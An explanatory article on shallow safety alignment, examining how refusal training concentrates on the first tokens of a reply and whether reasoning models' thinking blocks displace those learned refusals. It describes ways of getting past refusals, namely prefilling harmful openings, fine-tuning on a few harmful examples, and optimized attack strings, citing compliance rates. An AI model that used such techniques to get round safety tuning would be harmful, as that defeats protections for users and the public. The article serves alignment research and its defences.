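# How a thinking block displaces refusals learned at the first token of a reply

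## What does a thinking block put in front of a refusal?

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request, usually with a stock opening such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". In safety tuning, developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with violence, theft and similar harms. The standard methods date from when the first word a model produced was also the first word of its reply. Reasoning models, which have spread since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, write out their working before they reply, sometimes at a length of thousands of words. A refusal now comes after this text, and it isn't obvious that the old training still works there.

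### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the usual formal picture. A tokenizer turns the prompt into a sequence of tokens. Given that sequence, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product:

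$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, and the procedure never goes back to change a token. Early tokens therefore have a large effect on the rest of the reply. A reply that begins "I cannot" will most likely go on to decline, because text that opens this way usually does.

The prompt also contains a chat template, a fixed frame of marker tokens around the conversation. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a short header opens the assistant's turn. The last few tokens before the model starts writing are therefore the same for every request, harmless or not. Leong et al. (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that the safety mechanisms of chat models tend to be anchored in this template region.

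### How a model learns to refuse

A base model, fresh from training on web text, has no particular habit of refusing. Developers add one in two ways.

The first is training by example, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make that refusal more probable. The quantity that the training lowers is a sum over positions,

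$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the refusal before position $t$. The second is training by reward. Here the model writes its own replies, a scoring model trained on human preferences rates them, and the update makes highly rated replies more likely. (A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the scoring model and learns straight from pairs of better and worse replies.)

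Refusals usually open with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls such openings "safety trigger tokens".

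Qi and colleagues also explain why both kinds of training would mainly affect the opening of a reply. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, because it would be odd to give half the harmful answer and then decline. In training by reward, once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward has hardly any chance to penalize what would come after one. The result is shallow alignment, meaning safety tuning that changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still measures newer training against it.

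### Models that write before they answer

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes reasoning models as language models designed to generate long chains of internal reasoning before a final answer. The best-documented early one is DeepSeek-R1. It first writes a thinking block, which is reasoning text between an opening and a closing tag, and then the answer.

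*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, gives a tiny example. The user asks for 5 + 4, and the thinking block adds 4 to 5 in a couple of sentences and reaches 9. A tidy solution for the user follows the closing tag. Real thinking blocks are much longer. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, the model averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, a chat model without a thinking block, averaged 711 output tokens in total.

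The tags are ordinary tokens, but training makes a model likely to produce text that reads like reasoning after the opening tag and text addressed to the user after the closing tag. Software can use the tags to separate the two parts, and developers differ on what they show users. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *SAFECHAIN* that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o-series models from users, while DeepSeek-R1 displayed it.

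Developers produce reasoning models by two main routes. One is reasoning RL, reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers to tasks such as mathematics or code. In the purest case, an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the training software drew 16 outputs for each question. A rule checked the final answer, and a second rule checked that the reasoning stood between the tags. The software then compared each output's reward $r_i$ with those of its own group:

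$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format, 4 have the right answer (reward 1) and 12 have the wrong one (reward 0). The correct outputs get an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes the correct outputs more probable and the wrong ones less probable, including the thinking in each. Neither the format rule nor the answer rule depends on what the thinking contains or on harm.

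DeepSeek-R1 itself got more than this, including some safety tuning with the thinking block already in place. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a later stage of reinforcement learning that included a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek scored the entire output for harmlessness, including the thinking. This tuning was fairly light, since DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

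The other route is distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on reasoning text written by a stronger model. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples, about 600,000 of them reasoning samples. It did not use reinforcement learning on these models. This is again training by example, but most of the examples now begin with thinking.

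The smaller models had different training before distillation. Jiang and colleagues list the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama as starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through safety tuning, and the 8-billion-parameter one as starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model. Only some of the "R1 distilled models", which people tend to discuss as one family, therefore had a trained refusal to lose.

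### One request, two models

Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The table shows the order of the text in a chat model and in a reasoning model.

| Position | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | Header that opens the assistant's turn | The same kind of header |
| Start of the output | "I cannot", or the first words of a harmful answer | Opening tag, then the first words of the thinking, often something like "Okay, so" |
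| The tokens after that | Rest of the refusal or of the answer | More thinking, which may restate the request, raise objections to it or sketch a reply |
| End of the thinking | Does not exist | Closing tag |
| Start of the answer | Already past | "I cannot", or the first words of a harmful answer |

The words "I cannot" can appear in both columns, but they follow different text. In the chat model, the first token of the refusal depends only on the prompt, while in the reasoning model it also depends on perhaps several hundred tokens of thinking, which may already contain part of a plan for the burglary.

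Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, start from this contrast. A chat model has no room to deliberate, so it has to decide between refusing and complying at the boundary between prompt and reply. (In principle it could start to comply and then turn back, but that is just the kind of reply that safety tuning seldom contains.) A reasoning model can decide in any of three places:

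- At the end of the prompt. The request alone settles the outcome, and any thinking the model might write leads to the same place.
- During the thinking. The same prompt can lead to a refusal by way of one train of thought and to compliance by way of another.
- Where the answer begins. The thinking is complete, and the first tokens after the closing tag could still go either way.

A model "decides" at the point in the text after which nearly all continuations end the same way. The word is shorthand for these probabilities and doesn't imply anything else about what goes on in the model. That point can differ between requests, even within one model.

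It may also depend on how the model learned to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open models. Three were distilled: the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and Qwen3-8B, which learned from a much larger Qwen model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment, a form of safety tuning that teaches a model to recall safety policies and reason about them inside the thinking block. There is no record that the two models distilled from R1 had any safety training of their own. A difference between GPT-OSS-20B and the others could therefore come from its safety tuning and may not apply to thinking blocks in general.

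### Measuring where a refusal happens

Experiments on this question measure two error rates. One, the harmful compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, so a model that answers 33 of 330 harmful instructions has a rate of 10%. Papers often call this the attack success rate, or ASR, but Qi and colleagues use that name only when someone is attacking the model and otherwise say "harmfulness rate". Some papers grade replies instead of counting them. StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Yamaguchi and colleagues use, gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing it is, so an average of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean that the model complied 30% of the time.

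The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A model that turns down 5 of 100 harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, has a rate of 5%. Judging a model takes both this rate and the harmful compliance rate, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a rejection rate of 5.6% for its model, but that number doesn't measure over-refusal because the questions were written to test safety.

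Researchers mostly use two tools to find out where in the text a refusal comes from. One is the prefill, in which the experimenter writes the first part of a model's output, such as "I cannot", and the model continues from there. This works because each next-token probability depends on the text so far, whoever wrote it. With a reasoning model, the experimenter can also prefill the thinking block. Yamaguchi and colleagues fix the first sentence of the thinking and sample 15 continuations. Jiang and colleagues open the thinking block and immediately close it, so that the model answers directly. This prefill is called "empty thinking" below.

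A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), for example, reads from the activations at the assistant header whether the content is harmful. A prefill gives evidence about causes because it changes the text and shows what happens to the outcome. A probe only reads the activations, so its success shows that the information is present at that position, but not that the model uses it.

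The main hypothesis, displacement, is that a refusal learned in safety tuning survives the training that turns a chat model into a reasoning model. The refusal no longer triggers because thinking now occupies the position where the model learned to refuse. The following sections test this hypothesis, which can only hold for a model that learned to refuse before it learned to think.

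## How do we know that safety tuning acts on the first few words?

A thinking block can displace a learned refusal only if the refusal sits at the very start of a reply. The main evidence that it does comes from a paper Qi and colleagues published in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1. They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The developers of both had released the base model and the safety-tuned chat version, so Qi and colleagues could compare the two to see what the tuning had changed.

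Researchers had suspected this earlier. As Qi and colleagues note, Zhou et al. had proposed in 2023 that alignment training mostly changes the format of a model's replies, and Lin et al. had found that a tuned model and its base model become more alike as a text gets longer. Neither result was specifically about refusals.

### Giving an untuned model the first words of a refusal

A base model usually complies with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues ran both base models on HEx-PHI, their set of 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful. They then repeated the test with a prefill that made each reply begin with a standard refusal opening.

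| Model | No prefill | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The base models had no safety tuning at all. They had learned from ordinary text, where someone who starts to decline generally goes on declining, and five words of refusal were enough to bring them close to the chat models. (A bare "I apologize" worked less well, presumably because an apology can come before an answer too.)

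Training that only made these few words more probable after a harmful request would therefore produce a model that looks safe in an ordinary test. The table shows that this shortcut was possible, but it doesn't show that Meta's or Google's tuning worked this way.

### Comparing the two models at each token

To see where the tuning had acted, Qi and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the base model at every position. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. At position $k$ it is

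$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the reply up to that point, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The sum is zero if the two models make the same prediction and grows as they part ways.

Suppose only two tokens were possible, one starting a refusal and one starting an answer. If the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the tuned model gives 0.6 and 0.4 at a later position and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.02.

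Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the 330 instructions, produced by a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards, and had both models predict each next token of those answers. $D_1$ therefore compares the models when given only the request, and $D_{10}$ compares them when also given nine tokens of a harmful answer. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The tuned model's predictions a few words into a harmful answer were not very different from those of the model without safety tuning.

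The pattern also holds for a later model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a divergence that starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5 within about twenty tokens. The drop is steep, but the remaining divergence means that "shallow" tuning still affects the rest of the reply.

KL divergence also picks up every kind of difference, including tone and layout. Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model still rated higher than the tuned one, and most were line breaks, punctuation and similar formatting. The number of such tokens fell with position on harmful requests, from about 45 to 35, but it fell on harmless ones too, from about 30 to 25. Some of the decline is then probably a general feature of chat tuning, as Lin et al. had found. (For this count Bach and colleagues compared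 the base model of Llama 3.1 with the chat model of Llama 3, so the difference between versions may account for part of it.)

### Changing the opening and watching the outcome

The KL divergence measures how much the two models differ, but not whether the opening of a reply controls what follows. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the chat models finish it. Without a prefill, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied. With 5 prefilled tokens its harmful compliance rate was 42.1%, with 10 it was 51.5%, and with 40 it was 57.0%. About three quarters of the total rise came with the first five tokens, where the KL divergence was concentrated.

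The opening has a very large effect on the outcome but doesn't fully determine it. The curve flattens well short of 100%. Even with 40 tokens of a harmful answer in place, 43% of the continuations did not get the judge's top score, so the model kept some ability to stop or become vague.

Qi and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and recorded the loss and gradient size at each token position. The chat model had learned to give the first tokens of such answers a very low probability, so the loss and gradient were largest at those tokens, and the updates changed the model's predictions most there. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates would probably not have had this effect if safety tuning had built resistance throughout the reply.

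They then ran the reverse experiment, limiting how much fine-tuning could change the opening of the reply. Their fine-tuning objective has a separate constant for each token position, which limits how far the new model can move from the old one at that position. The limit was tight for the first five tokens and loose after that. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 88.9% of harmful requests under the ordinary objective and 4.6% under the constrained one. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%.

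This is the most direct evidence in the paper, since protecting the first five tokens preserved most of the behavior, but it only covers the opening of the reply. The constraint left later tokens nearly free to change, so the model may well have learned the harmful continuations but not reached them.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals somewhat. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. The constraint held this to 3.2% and barely reduced summary quality. Training on grade-school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%, and there the constraint lowered accuracy by about four points. Gemma's rate barely changed in either case. The effect of unrelated training on refusals evidently depends on the model and the data.

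### Why the training stops at the opening

Neither example refusals nor a tuned model's own scored replies are likely to contain a refusal that follows a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues add a piece of arithmetic to this explanation. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. If tuning takes the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is 1. An objective that looks only at whole replies has nothing left to improve.

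The training data may provide further evidence that safety tuning acts on the first few words. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi (not the Xiangyu Qi of the 2024 paper), Qiu and colleagues cut off the replies in preference datasets at various points and trained models on what was left. They found that the differences between preferred and rejected replies are often concentrated in the early tokens.

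Three papers from 2026 try to get further than this and derive shallowness from how training works.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that text becomes predictable once it is under way. It defines autoregressive consistency as the property that, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token of the reply a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. A model computes these probabilities by giving each possible token a score and converting the scores with a function called softmax. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes to the scores hardly alter the result, so the gradient through that position is small.

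In training by example, the pull on the correct token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request, the pull is 0.98. If it gives a token late in the refusal a probability of 0.99, the pull is 0.01. Direct preference optimization uses a different loss, but its gradient also splits into terms for single tokens, and the late terms shrink in the same way. The first update hardly changes the predictions at late positions, so those tokens stay predictable and the next update hardly changes them either. Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that this continues over any fixed number of steps.

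The proof assumes that the step size shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. It therefore applies better to light tuning than to heavy tuning.

The assumption is also stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the base models of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B give to refusals and harmful answers for 256 requests. The probabilities rise sharply after the first positions and then level off at around 0.5, where the pull is still half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a "soft" version of their assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do. That seems fair, because much of the signal late in a refusal must go into choosing between wordings, which teaches the model nothing about whether to refuse.

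The proof covers training by example and direct preference optimization, but not training on a model's own scored replies. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, deals with that case. Let $\text{Harm}(y)$ be a harm score between 0 and 1 for a complete reply, and let $h_t$ be the score one would expect on average given the first $t$ tokens. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

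$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The second term in the covariance is the weight change that would make token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is large when the choice of token at that position affects the expected harm, and zero when it doesn't.

When a model starts its reply to a harmful request, the expected harm might be 0.01 if it opens with a refusal and 0.9 if it opens with an answer. This large difference gives the first token a strong gradient. Once the model has written "I cannot", nearly every next token leaves the expected harm at about 0.01, so the choice between them produces almost no gradient. The same is true after a harmful opening if the expected harm stays at 0.9 whatever comes next, so the model never learns to switch to a refusal partway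 through. Young calls the point after which the outcome is fixed the "harm horizon".

Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimization, is too strong for real models. The argument assumes that the first few tokens determine the harm, and the prefill experiments show that this is only roughly true. The further result about how far each position ends up from the base model applies to weak safety pressure and treats the positions separately. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so a change made for one can affect others.

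The formula predicts, though, that tuning should act wherever the outcome is still open, which need not be at the first token. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, the model learns to write an assessment of the conversation before committing to a decision. The KL divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades.

Bach and colleagues give a different explanation, which would apply to any training on text. They argue that a late token depends on a longer stretch of context, and the gradient weakens as it passes through that context. They also argue that an early token affects every later prediction, so the weights that shape early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token counts only in its own term. They don't prove either mechanism, and the second is hard to make precise because there is no separate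 set of weights for early positions. In Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the gradients were large where the loss was large, and the low probability of those tokens is enough to explain that.

An experiment by Bach and colleagues is more informative than their theory. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, they lowered the score of every token that the base model preferred more strongly than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. Harmful compliance after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general tests changed by no more than a point or two. The method enlarges existing differences between the two models, so the tuning must have left some useful preference at later positions that was too weak to change the outcome.

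Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the first position is inherently special. They inserted a short passage from a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Gemma-2-9B chat model continued the harmful text more than 75% of the time, even though the reply had begun with a refusal. Apparently, the opening of a reply usually determines whether the model refuses or complies, but text inserted later can change that. This fits an explanation based on predictability better than one in which the first few tokens protect the rest of the reply.

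### What the model registers after a harmful opening

Models still seem to represent a request as harmful when a prefilled compliant opening gets them to answer it. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four small chat models by training a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. With a compliant opening prefilled, refusals of harmful requests dropped to between 0 and 5%. The probe's average scores for the requests the models now answered were still 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as for the ones they normally refused.

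Half of this result is true by construction, as Kwon acknowledges, because a model reads from left to right and nothing in the reply can change the activations over the prompt. The experiment does establish that the models had strongly represented the harm in these requests and complied anyway. With a weaker prefill, the models still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which ones. So the signal still had some influence on the reply, but the stronger prefill outweighed it.

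*Any-Depth Alignment* adds that when the software reinserts the assistant header partway through a reply, the activations at that header separate harmful from harmless text more clearly the deeper into the reply the header is.

Kwon then tested whether the prefilled opening suppresses some safety mechanism or the model just continues the text it has. Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the prefilled words. In the chat model, the share of harmful continuations fell sharply and some refusals came back. But two base models reacted in much the same way, with harmful content falling from 64% to 25% in the one with 1.5 billion parameters and from 68% to 30% in the one with 7 billion. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt made almost no difference. The base models had no safety tuning to suppress, so most of the effect must be ordinary continuation,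 the same tendency that Lyu and colleagues build their derivation on. Safety tuning did contribute, since when the opening's influence weakened, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

The main experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the base-model control went up to 7 billion. None of the models writes a thinking block. Kwon also detected refusals by matching stock phrases, which can miss a reply that declines in other words. The finding that continuation accounts for most of the effect fits well with the other evidence, but the exact proportions may not hold for larger models.

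### Training on replies that turn back

If tuning is shallow because the data never show a refusal after a harmful opening, one can put such examples in. Qi and colleagues did this with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text starts with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then breaks off, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, into the refusal. The loss is

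$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

so the model learns to produce the refusal given the bad start, and doesn't learn to produce the bad start. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which is an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers to them. The KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. Harmful compliance fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the same divergence in a reasoning model trained for safety and reports that it stays high along the output.

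The training also helped against attacks that did not edit the reply. Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4% when attackers added machine-optimized strings to the requests, and from 54.9% to 11.3% when they varied the sampling settings until one produced a harmful reply. The training protected less against further fine-tuning on harmful examples, which could still remove the refusals.

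The loss in general usefulness looked small. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But a model that has learned to break off in the middle of a reply might also do so on harmless questions that sound alarming. AlpacaEval doesn't focus on such questions, so its win rate isn't a measure of over-refusal.

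Young's analysis explains why the method should work. Penalizing the model at every position for failing to recover from a harmful opening creates a gradient where the usual objective has none. In the simplest case, the penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery. If the base model would recover 1% of the time, a constant of 3 raises that to about 17%.

Two other groups have since tested the remedy on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Bach and colleagues found that it cut harmful compliance under prefills from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their own method, which also adds training pressure at later tokens, cut it to 0.5%. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on ordinary refusal examples and another with the remedy. After 25 harmful tokens, the first complied 75.3% of the time and the second 3.8%. The three papers used nominally the same model or a close relative, but their rates without the remedy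 differ so much that only comparisons within each paper are informative.

Lyu and colleagues also tested harder cases. They had trained with openings of exactly 50 tokens, and harmful compliance rose to 20.9% when the opening was 100 tokens long. When the harmful passage came in the middle of a refusal, the rate was 18.4% for a 25-token passage and 34.3% for a 100-token one. Training on passages at random positions reduced these rates to 2.7% and 5.9%, but did no better than the original remedy against long harmful openings.

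## What should happen to that refusal when thinking comes first?

Safety tuning in a chat model raises $p(R \mid x)$, the probability of a reply $R$ that refuses, given only the prompt $x$, which includes the header that opens the assistant's turn. A reasoning model starts its answer after a thinking text $z$ and the closing tag $c$, so the probability that it refuses there is $p(R \mid x, z, c)$. Chat-style safety tuning did not directly train this probability, because its examples contained no thinking text or closing tag.

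The refusal may still survive. The harmful request is still in the context, and an answer after the closing tag starts much like an ordinary reply, so the habit could carry over. The model might also begin its thinking with "I can't help with this", and the rest of the refusal would probably follow. The claim that thinking displaces the refusal is therefore a guess about how far the habit generalizes. The main reason to expect it to generalize poorly is the prefill result for chat models, where five tokens of a harmful answer undid many refusals. A thinking block puts hundreds of tokens in the same place, but the comparison is loose because the thinking may be neutral or even contain arguments against the request.

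### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning RL could teach a model to refuse after thinking, but only if its tasks included something to refuse. They generally don't, because the reward depends on an answer that a program can check, and a request for help with a burglary has no correct answer to compare against. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained Qwen3, its family of open models, by example, after removing questions whose answers the developers could not easily verify. Reasoning RL followed, on 3,995 questions, each paired with a verifier. In 170 steps, it raised the largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 70.1 to 85.1, presumably without giving the model any practice at refusing after thinking.

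This reward doesn't penalize refusing a harmful request either. Reasoning RL can still weaken refusals indirectly, because the same weights produce both the mathematics and the refusals. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question. If one of them declined to answer, it would earn no accuracy reward, and the update would make it less probable. This effect is probably small, since a chat model hardly ever declines a mathematics problem. The training objective in *DeepSeek-R1* also has a term that penalizes drift from a reference model, but it gives refusals little protection, because DeepSeek computes it on outputs to the training questions and replaces the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

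The argument doesn't cover models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, which went through safety tuning with the thinking already in place.

### Who writes the opening tag

In some setups the model writes the opening thinking tag itself, so its first token could still be the start of a refusal instead. Reasoning training makes the tag very probable, but a strong enough tendency to refuse could in principle make a refusal more probable on a harmful request.

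In other setups, the chat template already contains the opening tag. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a study of when models can skip their reasoning, describes this as the default for existing reasoning models. The first token the model generates is then inside the thinking block. The model might still give "I", as the start of "I cannot", a probability of 0.98 right after the header, but the software never samples a token at that position.

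DeepSeek recommended forcing the tag for a practical reason. Its instructions for running the R1 models note that they sometimes wrote an empty thinking block and answered at once, which could make the answers worse. DeepSeek therefore advised users to start every output with the opening tag and a line break. The aim was better answers, but the change also makes it harder for the model to reply directly, which is where an old refusal would have the best chance. (For a later version, R1-0528, the model page that NVIDIA hosts lists this step as no longer required.)

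The same weights could therefore refuse at different rates under different templates. A measured refusal rate describes the model together with its template.

### Adding up over thinking texts

Since the chance of refusal can differ from one thinking text to another, the overall probability is a sum over all the texts that the model might write:

$$P(R \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(R \mid x, z, c)$$

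The first factor is the probability that the model writes the thinking text $z$, and the second is the probability that it refuses after that text. If the template inserts the opening tag, the tag counts as part of $x$.

Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of the thinking texts for some harmful request begin by naming the harm, and that the model refuses after 95% of these. The other 40% begin on the task, and the model refuses after 5% of these. Then

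$$P(R \mid x) = 0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59$$

In the example, the model refuses 59% of the time, and whether it refuses depends almost entirely on which kind of thinking it writes. Once the thinking is complete, nearly every run is close to certain to end in either refusal or compliance.

The total refusal rate can fall in two ways. If further training cuts the share of thinking texts that name the harm to 20%, the rate drops to 0.19 + 0.04 = 23%, although the model is just as likely as before to refuse after either kind of text. If the share stays at 60% but the model refuses after only half of those texts, the rate drops to 0.30 + 0.02 = 32%. Someone who reads only the final answers can't tell these cases apart.

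In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled eight thinking texts for each prompt and eight answers after each text. The share of refusals among the eight answers, $q$, estimates the second factor for that text. They then averaged $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. In the toy example, this quantity is about 0.97 given only the prompt and 0.19 once the thinking is fixed.

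The chat model's old refusal rate hardly appears in the sum, which is the displacement hypothesis in terms of the formula. The old rate could appear in the term where $z$ is empty, if the two tags alone make little difference. But with ordinary thinking, the model almost never writes an empty $z$, so it could refuse 98% of the time in the old position and still have a total refusal rate of 59%, or of 5%.

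### Displacement, erosion and absence

Displacement is only one possible reason a reasoning model refuses too little. The reasoning training may have weakened the refusal (erosion), or the starting model may never have learned to refuse (absence). DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clear case of absence, since DeepSeek trained it from a base model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, come closest to stating displacement in print. They write that thinking "suppresses" a model's intrinsic safety. Their evidence is that distilled R1 models do badly on harmful requests with thinking on and much better with it off. But the comparison includes the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen, neither of which has a record of safety tuning before distillation. Yamaguchi and colleagues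 note that the Qwen started from a model specialized in mathematics. If these two models refuse well with thinking off, they may have learned to do so during distillation, perhaps from the 200,000 or so samples that weren't reasoning samples. Thinking could still suppress a refusal learned this way, but that refusal would not date from before distillation.

The three explanations predict different results for the usual tests, at least when each holds alone:

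| Test | Displacement | Erosion | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking | Refusals return to nearly the starting model's rate | Refusals stay well below the starting model's rate | Refusals stay rare, as in the starting model |
| Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | About as strong as in the starting model, even before a harmful answer | Weaker than in the starting model | Missing, though the model may still register harm |
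| Fixed opening sentence that points to refusal | More refusals | More refusals, perhaps fewer than under displacement | More refusals, by ordinary continuation |

Empty thinking looks like the best of these tests because it puts the first word of the answer only two tags later than the chat model had it. But if the developer also replaced the chat template, an old refusal that depended on the old markers might not return, and displacement would then look like erosion. *The Zero-Step Thinking* uses a variant in which the thinking block contains a stock sentence to the effect that the thinking is finished. If position alone matters, even this sentence could prevent a few refusals.

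A low refusal rate with empty thinking could mean that reasoning training eroded the model's refusals or that the model never had them. Telling these apart requires measuring the starting model. If it refused 98% of harmful requests before the reasoning training, the refusals were there to begin with.

To test for the internal signal, the probe has to detect refusal rather than harmfulness. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite Zhao et al., who found that models represent the two separately. A model that never learned to refuse may well encode that a request concerns a crime, so a probe for harm could succeed under all three explanations. The natural comparison is with the starting model at the same tokens.

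Ri and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Under pure displacement, such a probe would not necessarily do well on harmful requests, because the old signal would be strong before both refusals and harmful answers. Theirs did well, so either the prompt still influences the outcome through the thinking or the thinking matters less than displacement assumes. A probe on the prompt alone can also miss a signal that is lost much later, such as the drop that *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports in the last tokens of the thinking block.

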